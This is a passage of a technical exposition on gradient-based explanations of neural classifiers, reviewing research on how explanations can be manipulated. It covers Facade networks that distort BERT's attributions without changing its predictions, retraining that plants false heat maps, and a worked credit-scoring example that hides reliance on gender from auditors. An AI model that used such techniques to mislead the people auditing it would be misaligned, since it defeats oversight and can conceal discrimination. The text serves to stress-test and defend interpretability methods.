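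Benchmarks have not settled whether to explain logits or probabilities. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained classifiers to react to a hidden trigger, so they knew which pixels mattered. Grad-CAM and related methods did better with probabilities, and methods like Integrated Gradients did better with logits, which is the reverse of what Lerma and Lucas recommend. Yet *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that a variant of Integrated Gradients scored worse with logits in all nine settings. None of these comparisons deliberately added a large $g$, so they do not test the case in which a logit map is most misleading.

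### Logits as a model of the data

If anyone can give a logit any gradient, why do the logit gradients of ordinary classifiers often outline the object in the picture? Srinivas and Fleuret looked for an answer in a second reading of the logits. Define a joint probability density over inputs and classes,

$$p(x, y = c) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{Z},$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the total equal to one. Dividing by the sum over classes gives back the softmax probabilities, so the formula is consistent with the classifier. But it also describes how common each input is. If all classes are equally common, then

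$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y = c) = \nabla_x f_c(x),$$

because $Z$ does not depend on $x$. Statisticians call this gradient the score. It points in the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class. Adding $g$ multiplies the implied density of every input by $e^{g(x)}$, up to a constant, and leaves the class probabilities alone. The free part of the logits is therefore a statement about which images are common, and classification never tests it.

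Their hypothesis is that logit gradients look meaningful when this implicit density resembles the true distribution of images. To test it, they needed to improve or worsen the resemblance. They used score-matching, a technique that Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, which trains a model's score to match that of the data. Nobody knows the score of the data, but integration by parts turns the mismatch into an expression that needs only samples:

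$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{trace}\big(\nabla_x^2 f_c(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla_x f_c(x)\|^2\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

The trace of the Hessian adds up the logit's curvature along every input dimension. Making the trace negative and the gradient small at real images puts those images near peaks in the density. Computing the trace exactly is too slow for a large network, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it from how much the logit changes when they add a little noise to the image. They also penalised very large curvature, because otherwise the density collapses into a spike at each training image.

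They trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One was trained normally, one with score-matching added, one with "anti-score-matching", which pushed the curvature the opposite way, and one with a penalty on only the size of the gradient. To examine each model's density, they started from random inputs and changed them step by step to raise the logit of a chosen class. The GAN-test score is the share of the resulting images that a separately trained classifier assigned to that class.

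| Training | Accuracy | GAN-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Next, Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients with the image's average colour and measured how accurately each network classified the altered images. They measured accuracy rather than logits because part of the logits can change without affecting the probabilities. The score-matched and gradient-norm networks did best, and the anti-score-matched network did worst. The top two might simply have been better at classifying damaged images, so Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test using each network's gradients to choose the pixels but only the baseline to classify the images. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-norm networks were better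 than the baseline's own at identifying pixels the baseline didn't need.

This supports a link between density and good-looking gradients, but it is awkward for anyone who uses gradients to explain a particular model. If a map works better when it comes from a different network, it probably works because it shows where the object is, which is information about the picture rather than the model.

The experiments do not show that density is the cause. Score-matching and the gradient-norm penalty both make the logits smoother, and smoothness alone might produce cleaner gradients. The gradient-norm network had no explicit density objective but got the highest GAN-test score in the table. But the gap between it and the score-matched network may be noise. In a wider search, four score-matched networks that differed only in the strength of the curvature penalty scored 69%, 86%, 64% and 78%.

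The baseline fits the hypothesis poorly. Its implied density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, yet its GAN-test score shows that its logits contained a good deal of information about the classes.

### Later evidence, and a simpler explanation

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, compared classifiers' gradients with the scores from diffusion models, image generators trained to estimate this quantity. The resemblance grew as training made the classifiers less sensitive to small changes in the input, then declined when too much of this training hurt accuracy. They attribute the resemblance to low sensitivity in directions that leave the data manifold, and argue that an ideal classifier's gradients would show only the parts of an image that distinguish the classes. This is a narrower claim than saying that the gradients match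 the whole distribution of images.

Recent evidence also suggests that a better density model does not always give better gradients. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a series of networks with objectives ranging from pure classification to pure density modelling, using the same reading of the logits. They compared the networks' attribution maps with regions that people had clicked on as useful for recognising an object. Networks trained on a mixture of the two objectives gave the best match.

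In *Discriminative Score Function*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated images from ordinary pretrained networks without retraining them, so such networks hold information about what images look like. Their method extracts this information using gradients of a loss with respect to the weights, and does not show whether logit gradients also reveal it.

None of these studies explains why ordinary training should give $g$ a sensible form. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, may act like a mild penalty on large gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) examines a related link between this procedure and curvature with respect to the input, but it uses log-probabilities, which $g$ cannot affect.

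A simpler explanation comes from the last layer, where each logit is $f_k = w_k \cdot a(x) + b_k$ and $a(x)$ holds the activations of the layer before. A gradient step on the usual loss changes $w_k$ in proportion to $(t_k - p_k)\,a(x)$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Both $t_k$ and $p_k$ sum to one over the classes, so the changes to the weight vectors sum to zero, and these steps leave the average weight vector at its random starting value. This average starts small when there are many classes, and the common practice of shrinking weights during training makes it smaller.

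The average logit should then have only a small gradient, so each logit's gradient would be close to the gradient of that logit minus the average, which the probabilities determine. On this account, logit gradients in ordinary image classifiers are informative because training leaves their free part small, whether or not the network has learned a good density. The argument does not hold for training procedures that rescale each weight's step separately, and GPT-2's offset shows that the free part can be large in a real model. Anyone with access to the logits can check a network by comparing the gradient of the average logit with the gradient of the logit they want to explain.

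## How can an added network change the gradients but not the predictions?

Adding the same function to every logit does not change the loss gradient, so it does not affect explanations computed from the loss. Wang and colleagues found a way to distort the loss gradient too, by adding the outputs of a second network, which they call a Facade model, to those of a trained classifier. The Facade model gives every class nearly the same score, so it rarely changes which class scores highest, but its scores have large gradients.

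### Adding values and adding slopes

Let $f_k(x)$ be the original classifier's logit for class $k$ and $g_k(x)$ the Facade's. The merged model and its gradient are

$$\tilde f_k(x) = f_k(x) + g_k(x), \qquad \nabla_x \tilde f_k(x) = \nabla_x f_k(x) + \nabla_x g_k(x).$$

The original network and the Facade both contribute to the summed logits and the summed gradients, but the larger contribution can come from a different network in each sum. Suppose the original's logits for two classes differ by 4 and the Facade's differ by 0.01, while the original's slopes are around 2 and the Facade's are around 20. The combined model then predicts the same label as the original, but its gradient comes mostly from the Facade.

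The Facade's scores cannot be exactly equal across classes everywhere in input space, because they would then cancel in the softmax. They have to differ somewhere close to the input, even if they are equal at the input itself.

A toy language with two words shows how this can happen. Each word has an embedding of one number, −1 for "bad" and 1 for "good". A sentiment classifier has the single logit $f(x) = 2x$ for "positive", and the Facade is

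$$g(x) = 10x(1 - x^2).$$

| Input | Original logit | Facade logit | Merged logit | Original slope | Merged slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ("bad") | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | −18 |
| 0.5 (no word) | 1 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1 ("good") | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −18 |

Both models give "good" a 0.881 probability of being positive and "bad" a 0.119 probability. Yet the merged model's slope has the wrong sign at both words. The two models' predictions differ widely at an input of 0.5, which no sentence in this language contains.

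Suppose every sentence now has a second word, an article, coded as −1 for "a" and 1 for "the". The original model uses only the first word and the Facade uses only the article, so the merged logit is $2x_1 + 10x_2(1 - x_2^2)$. For "good" with "the", the merged model's gradient is $(2, -20)$. The attribution formula that Wang and colleagues use then gives "good" 9% of the attribution and "the" 91%, whereas "good" gets all of it in the original model. Replacing "the" with "a" doesn't change the output of either the original or the merged model.

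### Writing the sum as one network

The merged model can also be a single network in which the two originals run side by side. Suppose a layer of the original multiplies its activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W_f$, and the matching layer of the Facade multiplies $b$ by $W_g$. Stacking the activations and placing the two matrices on the diagonal of a larger one gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} W_f & 0 \\ 0 & W_g \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} W_f\,a \\ W_g\,b \end{pmatrix}.$$

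The zero blocks keep either half from affecting the other. Wang and colleagues used transformers, the standard design for language models, whose other parts can be merged in the same way. Attention heads already work in parallel, so the merged layer has more of them. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations by their average and spread, has to treat the two halves separately or it would mix them. The halves are combined only at the output layer, which adds their logits.

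Since the single network computes the same function as the sum, the chain rule guarantees the same input gradients. One detail does affect the attributions. Each token now has a longer embedding, made up of a vector $e_f$ for the original and a vector $e_g$ for the Facade, and the dot product in the attribution formula adds the two parts:

$$\nabla_{e_f} \ell \cdot e_f + \nabla_{e_g} \ell \cdot e_g.$$

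So half of the gradient still contains the original network's slopes, but they are no longer visible once the formula reduces each token to one number.

### Why text leaves so much room

The toy models agree on every sentence their language allows, and the same is possible for models of real text. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, about 30,000 tokens for the models in these experiments, so there are only finitely many inputs of a given length, and each is a separate point in embedding space. The earlier finite-sample example used a function that changed the slope at one test point and faded out before the next. The same method works for all possible text inputs at once, so two language models could return identical outputs for every possible sentence and still have unrelated gradients at all of them.

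Digital photographs are also discrete, since each pixel usually has 256 levels per colour. But neighbouring levels are much closer together than words are, so a function would have to bend far more sharply to fit a steep slope between them without changing the output at either level.

This argument is an inference from how language models represent text, and Wang and colleagues do not make it. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for it, noting that the valid embeddings form a finite set and that a model never sees most of the vectors between them during training.

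They also found that ordinary models behave sensibly between word embeddings. When they gave Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, a blend of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas" and asked whether the result was red, its answer shifted smoothly between "yes" and "no" as the blend changed. When asked for the most common colour, Llama 3 and some of the other models answered "green" for blends partway between the two. Ordinary training seems to produce moderate behaviour between words even though no data require it. This makes a Facade-like gradient unlikely to arise by accident, but someone could still build one deliberately.

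The gaps between words also complicate Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a line that crosses those gaps. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) object that points on this line can be very far from any real word, so they take gradients at or near real words along the way. Their method beat standard Integrated Gradients on almost every measure they used for sentiment and question answering.

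However, a Facade's slopes can be most misleading at real words. In the toy language, "bad" and "good" are a distance of 2 apart. Estimating the change in the merged logit from the slopes at those two words alone gives −36, but the actual change is 4. Even on ordinary models, Sinha Roy and Kundu's attributions missed the total change in output by a median of 15% to 31%, depending on the task and model. They did not test manipulated models.

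### Does a confident model make this easier?

A confident classifier looks like an easy target, because its loss gradient is close to zero and almost any addition might swamp it. For summed logits this turns out to be wrong. With two classes and "positive" as the prediction, the merged probability is $\tilde p = \sigma(f + g)$ and the loss gradient is

$$\nabla_x \ell = -(1 - \tilde p)\,(\nabla_x f + \nabla_x g).$$

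As with the probability gradient of a single model, the factor $1 - \tilde p$ shrinks every slope by the same proportion, so a Facade slope of 20 still contributes ten times as much as an original slope of 2. The same holds with more than two classes. This point follows from Wang and colleagues' formulas, though they do not discuss it.

The networks' confidence in their predictions would matter if the merged model averaged probabilities instead of adding logits. Each network's logit gradients would then be multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.018 for the original model at a logit of 4 and 0.25 for a Facade that gives both classes equal probability, so the Facade's gradients would become 14 times larger relative to the original's.

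If the original model's logits are flat around the input, even modest slopes in the Facade would dominate the combined gradient. A logit can level off this way once the evidence is strong enough. Some confident models may have such plateaus, but a high probability alone does not show that a model has one.

The label is harder to change when the original model is more confident, because the Facade can change it only if the Facade's score for another class exceeds its score for the predicted class by more than the original model's lead. A lead of 4 therefore allows much larger differences between the Facade's scores than a lead of 0.1.

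### What happened to BERT's explanations

Wang and colleagues used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained a copy for each of four tasks:

- deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (natural language inference)
- finding the answer to a question in a passage
- deciding whether a short biography describes a surgeon or a physician.

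They added a smaller transformer to each model as the Facade. One version had large gradients on the first word of the input, and the other on stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). They also repeated the sentiment experiment with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time.

The original and merged models gave the same prediction 99% of the time for sentiment and 98% for inference. Adding the first-word Facade barely changed accuracy, which went from 92.7% to 92.8% for sentiment and from 90.7% to 90.5% for inference. For biographies, accuracy fell from 95.85% to 95.53%, which is one more mistake among 313 examples. On its own, the Facade did about as well as guessing on the first two tasks, scoring 48.5% on two-way sentiment and 32.9% on three-way inference.

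This agreement is weak. The comparison covers only labels on a finite set of examples, and 1% or 2% of those labels changed. Wang and colleagues did not report how much the probabilities changed.

The explanations changed far more. The table gives the percentage of inputs for which the first word had the highest attribution, before and after adding the first-word Facade.

| Task | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
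|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Inference | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Biographies | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |
| Sentiment (LSTM) | 2.1 → 81.2 | 2.1 → 81.2 | 6.1 → 3.8 |

Integrated Gradients changed little, largely because it adds up slopes along a path and so follows changes in the output. The stop-word Facade had a similar effect. It raised the share of examples in which the plain gradient ranked a stop word highest from 13.9% to 97.2% for sentiment and from 5.1% to 79.2% for inference.

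The added network can make a word rank first without giving it all the attribution. In the sentiment experiment, the first word's average share under the plain gradient rose from 6.2% to 67.8%, leaving about a third for the other words. The Facade alone put 99.3% on the first word. If the merged attributions were a weighted average of the two networks' attributions, the Facade's weight would be about two thirds. This estimate is rough because gradients with opposite signs can cancel.

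For question answering, the same estimate gives the Facade a weight of only about a ninth, so it did not dominate the gradient. The first word's share rose from 1.0% to 11.4%, which still ranked it first about half the time because the rest was split among the many words of the question and passage.

The stop-word version did even worse on this task. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 77.0% to 73.4%, so at least 3.6% of the answers changed. Even so, a stop word ranked first in only 40.8% of examples, up from 12.1%. Wang and colleagues do not explain why question answering was harder to manipulate, but these results are their clearest sign that a Facade does not automatically both preserve the predictions and dominate the gradients.

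For sentiment and inference, they also trained the original classifier further to reduce its gradients before adding the Facade. For sentiment, this raised the first word's share under the plain gradient from 67.8% to 91.1%. The extra training must have changed the slopes of the logits, because higher confidence alone would only change the factor $1 - \tilde p$, which cancels out of the share.

Integrated Gradients also became easier to manipulate in this version, with the first word ranked highest in 47.8% of sentiment examples but only 5.6% of inference examples. There are no scores for the retrained original model without a Facade, so it is unclear how much of the 47.8% the Facade caused. Because retraining also changed the original model, this result is weaker evidence of what an added network can do alone.

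### Removing and replacing words

Two other tools use gradients to choose which words to change, then check the model's output. Input reduction repeatedly removes the word with the lowest attribution, as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining words are supposed to be the ones that matter. The stop-word Facade raised the share of stop words among them from 21.7% to 61.5% in the sentiment examples and from 16.0% to 63.1% in the inference examples, but only from 24.2% to 28.1% in question answering.

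Only stop words remained in 28.3% of sentiment examples for the merged model, compared with 4.8% for the original model. The Facade changed the order in which the tool removed words, so the tool arrived at a different set that happens to preserve the label. Although the merged model gives these leftover words the same label as the full sentence, it would be wrong to conclude that they drove its prediction for the full sentence.

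HotFlip swaps words to make a classifier change its answer. It uses the gradient to estimate the effect of a swap, and the version in these experiments starts with the word that has the largest gradient. In the toy language, the gradient on "the" is −20, so HotFlip would estimate that switching to "a" changes the merged logit by 40, but the actual change is zero.

On BERT, HotFlip needed about one extra swap with the first-word Facade. One swap changed the label for 31.7% of sentiment examples with the original model, while 31.4% took two with the merged model, where the first swap was usually spent on the first word. The stop-word Facade disrupted HotFlip more, because HotFlip worked through the stop words before reaching words that mattered to the prediction. Someone who used HotFlip to measure robustness could wrongly conclude from these wasted swaps that the merged model was more robust.

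Wang and colleagues deliberately made the training data for the biography task gender-biased. Adding the network lowered the average plain-gradient attribution of a gendered pronoun from 15% above that of a typical token to 56% below it. Pronouns still scored well above average under Integrated Gradients.

### Limits and later work

Wang and colleagues present the Facade as a worst-case stress test. It shows that someone who controls a model can change its gradients without changing its predictions, but not that gradients are misleading in unaltered models. They chose to add a network after early trials in which training a single language model both to predict and to produce misleading gradients noticeably reduced its accuracy. They expected methods that use only outputs, such as LIME and SHAP, to be unaffected, and left open whether one model could mislead every kind of explanation at once.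 They advised using several explanation methods that differ as much as possible.

They also considered removing the manipulation by training the merged model further, or by training a new model to copy its outputs. Either step produces a different model, so if the explanation changed, an auditor could not tell whether the original gradients had been misleading or the new model worked differently.

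Nobody seems to have published a replication on newer language models, although researchers still develop gradient explanations for them. *Grad-ELLM* (2026), for example, proposes a method for models that generate text one token at a time. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven attribution methods on large language models by checking whether the methods could find a relevant piece of text in a long input, but it did not add a second network.

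The algebra does not depend on a model's size, so a Facade could in principle work on a current model. Keeping the predictions the same would be harder when the output is long text. If each generated token independently had a 99% chance of matching the original model's, a 100-token passage would match completely only 37% of the time.

The closest later work concerns feature visualisation, which uses gradients to create a picture that strongly activates a chosen part of a network, as a clue to what that part detects. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) adds a "fooling circuit" that changes these pictures without changing how the network behaves on natural images. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) changes the pictures without adding to the network's architecture.

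## How much do gradients depend on behaviour away from the data?

In the toy language, the merged model's slopes could be wrong at every word because no sentence falls between two words. Photographs and loan applications vary more smoothly, but models that agree on them can still have different slopes in directions off the data manifold. For example, an applicant's tax bill largely follows from their income, so training barely limits how a model responds when one changes without the other.

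### Slopes along the data surface and slopes that leave it

Anders and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose the data lie on a smooth surface $S$ with $d$ dimensions, inside an input space with $D$ dimensions. At any point on the surface, the gradient of a model $g$ splits into two parts,

$$\nabla g = P\nabla g + (I - P)\nabla g,$$

where $P$ keeps the part that runs along the surface and $I - P$ keeps the part perpendicular to it. If another model $\tilde g$ has the same output everywhere on $S$, a small step along the surface changes both outputs by the same amount, so $P\nabla \tilde g = P\nabla g$. The perpendicular parts can differ in any way at all.

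To see why, choose coordinates near a point so that $u$ gives the position along the surface and $t_1, t_2, \dots$ measure the distance from it in each perpendicular direction. Then define

$$\tilde g(u, t) = g(u, 0) + \sum_j v_j(u)\, t_j.$$

On the surface every $t_j$ is zero, so the two models agree. But the slope of $\tilde g$ in the direction of $t_j$ is $v_j(u)$, which we can choose freely. A curved surface needs many such patches, which the proof blends with smooth weights that always add up to one. All the patches have the same value on the surface, so the slopes of the weights cancel and the blend keeps the chosen slopes.

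The theorem covers whole explanation maps. For any classifier with bounded slopes and any target map, there is another classifier that has the same outputs on all the data and a gradient map that differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. The proof rescales the gradient and the target so that every component lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Each of the $d$ components along the surface can then differ from the target by at most 1, and the other $D - d$ match it exactly. Anders and colleagues extend the result to gradient times input and to one version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

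The bound is less strict than it looks. Anders and colleagues estimated the surface with 30 dimensions in their experiments on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures with 784 pixels each. That makes $d/D$ about 0.038, which allows a typical error of 0.2 per pixel on a scale one unit wide. If the target were a bright shape covering a tenth of the picture, a blank map would have a mean squared error of only 0.025, which is below the bound. The theorem alone does not guarantee that anyone could see the shape.

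The proof also measures slopes in coordinates that line up with the surface, and the bound can fail if we measure them pixel by pixel. Suppose every image in the data is a uniform grey, so the images differ only in brightness and $d = 1$. If a model has a slope of −0.5 at every pixel, any model that agrees with it on grey images must have slopes that add up to $-0.5D$. If the target is +0.5 at every pixel, the mean squared error is then at least 1 instead of $1/D$. For a target unrelated to the data, only about $d/D$ of its squared length lies along the surface, so the bound gives a fair idea of what is possible. A target that resembles a real change in the data is much harder to reproduce.

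The theorem proves that a suitable function exists, but not that a given network can represent it or that training would find it. It also assumes that the data lie on an infinitely thin surface, whereas camera noise spreads real photographs into a band around it. If two models agree within $e$ up to a distance $s$ on either side of the surface, then by the earlier bound their average slopes across that band differ by at most $e/s$. With $e = 0.001$ and $s = 0.01$, that is 0.1. Noise in the data therefore slightly limits how much the models' average perpendicular slopes can differ, and the limit becomes tighter as the noise increases.

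### A credit model that hides its use of gender

For data on a flat surface, Anders and colleagues show the manipulation with a few lines of arithmetic. A bank scores applicants with the logit

$$z = 0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}},$$

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income runs from 0 to 1. A man with an income of 0.5 gets a logit of 0.95 and a 72% probability of a loan. A woman with the same income gets −0.85 and 30%. Anyone who looks at the gradient will see the discrimination, because gender accounts for 90% of the total slope.

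The bank now adds a column for tax paid. Everyone pays tax at 40%, so $0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{tax}}$ is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the logit without changing a single decision. Adding it 1,000 times gives

$$\tilde z = 0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 400.1\,x_{\text{income}} - 1000\,x_{\text{tax}}.$$

The man's logit is now $0.9 + 200.05 - 200$, which is still 0.95. But gender's share of the total slope has fallen from 90% to 0.06%, and its share of gradient times input for this man has fallen from 95% to 0.2%. Either explanation suggests that the bank looks only at money.

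The slopes are correct for the new formula. If income rose by 0.01 and tax stayed the same, the logit would rise by about 4. For a real applicant, tax would also rise by 0.004, which would cancel almost all of that increase. The logit would then rise by 0.001, the same as in the original model.

The gender slope is still 0.9. Men and women can have the same income and tax, so a change of gender alone stays on the data surface, and the bank can only make the gender slope look small by making other slopes larger. If the form also recorded a title, Mr or Ms, that always matched gender, the bank could move the whole weight of 0.9 from gender to title, and the gender slope would be zero.

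With a multiplier of 1,000, a small error in a real record could change the prediction a lot. If a clerk entered the woman's tax as 0.199 instead of 0.2, her logit would rise by 1 and her probability would rise from 30% to 54%. But the bank doesn't need such a large multiplier. With a multiplier of 10, the weights are $(0.9, 4.1, -10)$, gender's share is still only 6%, and the same error raises her logit by only 0.01.

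Anders and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the data surface. Here, every applicant satisfies $n \cdot x = 0$ with $n = (0, 0.4, -1)$, so the projection of a gradient $w$ is

$$Pw = w - \frac{w \cdot n}{n \cdot n}\, n.$$

The denominator $n \cdot n$ is 1.16. The value of $w \cdot n$ is 0.04 for the original model and 1160.04 for the altered one, but both projections are the same.

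| Gradient of the logit | Gender | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Altered model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |
| Either model, projected | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

The projected gradient again reveals the discrimination, with gender making up 88% of the total. It is less informative about income and tax. It gives tax a positive slope, although the original formula does not depend on tax, and the relative sizes of the income and tax slopes depend on the units. If the bank recorded tax in units a tenth the size, so that tax was four times income, the projected slopes would be about 0.006 for income and 0.024 for tax. Only their combined effect stays the same. When income rises by one unit and tax rises with it, the logit goes up by 0.1 in either case.

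An auditor could also look for applicants who break the 40% rule, because the two formulas give them different scores. Adding any number of applicants who follow the rule would not help. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes the same argument about scientific models, whose data often cover only a thin part of the input space. In one simulation, 60 small networks learned to predict the offspring of one kind of cross between pea plants, then made predictions for another kind. Among the networks with close to the best test loss, the average spread in the predicted probabilities was 0.095. It fell to 0.029 when the training data also contained labelled examples of other crosses, including the kind being predicted. This experiment compared probabilities, not gradients, but the disagreement has the same cause.

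### Retraining image classifiers

Nobody can write down the data surface for photographs, so Anders and colleagues retrained networks to approximate what the theorem promises. Starting from a trained classifier $g$, they adjusted a copy $\tilde g$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \|g(x_i) - \tilde g(x_i)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \|h_{\tilde g}(x_i) - h^t\|^2,$$

where $h_{\tilde g}$ is the copy's explanation map and $h^t$ is the target, a picture of the number 42. The first sum keeps the class scores close to the original's, and the second pulls every explanation towards the 42. They set $\gamma$ to 4.

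On test images, the explanations scored about 0.8 for similarity to the 42, where 1 means identical. A single retrained network showed the 42 under the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although the Facade model had mostly failed to manipulate Integrated Gradients. Anders and colleagues report that accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. That fits their results for handwritten digits and clothing, but on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points from 92.5%. The outputs therefore matched only approximately, and least closely on the most realistic images.

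To project these explanations, they first had to estimate the surface around each image. For digits and clothing, they fitted a 30-dimensional plane through the image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed for CIFAR10 because an image's nearest neighbours were quite different from it. They instead trained an autoencoder for each class, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, and used the plane spanned by the directions in which the reconstruction changed most as the code changed. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

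After projection, the maps of the original and retrained networks looked alike, so the retraining had mainly changed slopes in directions that leave the surface. Anders and colleagues then tried to defeat the projection by retraining networks to produce the 42 in the projected maps. These maps were considerably harder to manipulate, even when $\gamma$ was 9.

The remedy depends on how well someone can estimate the surface. Anders and colleagues can justify the autoencoder method only for an ideal autoencoder that reconstructs every image perfectly, and they call estimating the surface resource-intensive and challenging for ImageNet, where the photographs are larger and more varied. Projection also removes real information, because the model's response to an unusual input, such as a sticker on a road sign, may lie mostly in the directions that projection discards.

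Retraining itself does work on ImageNet. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, inspired the work of Anders and colleagues. They took three pretrained networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and continued training them with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}.$$

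The added term was small when the explanation was wrong in a chosen way. Different versions pushed the heat map towards the edges of the image, lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, or moved the map's centre of mass. The classification term kept the correct label probable but did not require the new network's probabilities to match the old one's, so the agreement was looser than Anders and colleagues aimed for.

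Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's best guess, fell by around 2 points. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if any of the five best guesses is right, fell by around 1 point. ResNet50 had the largest top-1 drop, from 76.1% to 73.0%, so at least 3.1% of its predicted labels must have changed. The share could be higher because some changes turn a wrong label into a right one.

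Heo and colleagues also tested whether retraining a model to mislead one explanation method misled others. The table shows the results for heat maps pushed towards the edges of the image. Each number is the percentage of 10,000 test images whose map came close enough to the target, by a threshold they chose. They computed the relevance propagation and plain gradient maps at a late layer, not at the pixels.

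| Network | Retrained against | Grad-CAM | Relevance propagation | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Relevance propagation | 0.8 | 87.5 | 66.8 |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50 | Relevance propagation | 42.1 | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet121 | Relevance propagation | 35.7 | 26.6 | 88.2 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8 | 0.4 | 92.1 |

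Heo and colleagues emphasise that the manipulation transfers between methods, but it transfers unevenly. Retraining against relevance propagation usually changed the plain gradient too, but retraining against Grad-CAM barely changed relevance propagation. Anyone who compared the Grad-CAM and relevance propagation maps in that case would have seen a conflict.

In another experiment, they tried to swap the explanations for an elephant and a fire engine in the same picture. The swap worked on about 95% of pictures for VGG19 when they trained and tested with relevance propagation, but it almost never worked for DenseNet121. Some explanations are evidently much harder to produce than others, which the theorem gives no reason to expect.

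Their other tests suggest that the changes would be hard to spot. Adding small random noise to a retrained network's weights did not restore the old explanations. Retraining a classifier that predicted income from census data hid the importance of race and sex with essentially no change in accuracy.

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, instead exploited an unused direction inside the network. Grad-CAM relies on slopes with respect to feature maps, so they added a feature map that always held the same picture, such as a smiley face. They connected it to the next layer with large weights and subtracted its constant contribution. The new map never varies on real data, like the difference between 40% of income and tax, so the logit can be extremely sensitive to it without any effect on the output. The explanation became the smiley face, while VGG-16's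 accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.59%. Another version changed the explanations only when a particular sticker appeared in the image. Viering and colleagues stress that Grad-CAM is not "broken" for normally trained networks.

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues likewise modified a pretrained model in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, changing many popular measures of feature importance with little loss of accuracy. Their method can hide a model's discriminatory use of a sensitive feature.

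### Models that nobody altered

These manipulations were deliberate, but ordinary training also leaves the slopes perpendicular to the data undetermined. Anders and colleagues suggest that these slopes are then essentially random, and that this randomness makes raw gradient maps look noisy.

Let $W$ be the weights of the first layer. For a training input $x_i$, a gradient step changes $W$ by a multiple of $\delta_i x_i^{\top}$, where $\delta_i$ holds the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. If a direction $v$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $x_i^{\top} v = 0$, and no step ever changes $Wv$. The slope of the trained model in that direction is

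$$\nabla_x f(x) \cdot v = s(x) \cdot W v = s(x) \cdot W_0 v,$$

where $s(x)$ holds the slopes of the output with respect to the first layer and $W_0$ holds the random starting weights. Two networks that saw the same data in the same order can therefore have unrelated slopes along $v$. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, reduces these leftovers, and the result is no longer exact if the training procedure rescales each weight's step separately.

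If this is an important cause of disagreement, gradients should depend heavily on the starting weights, especially with few training examples. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) reports an extreme case. The study used gradient size to select molecular features related to heat stress in corals. Thirteen samples can cover at most thirteen directions, however many molecules the researchers measure. When only the random seed changed, the selected features overlapped no more than random selections would, with a stability index between 0.00 and 0.06, where 1 means identical selections. When networks shared their starting weights but trained on different subsets of the samples, the index was higher, at 0.13 to 0.30, so the gradients depended more on the starting weights than on the coral samples. A t-test, a simple statistical test, selected the same features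 every time because it involves no random start.

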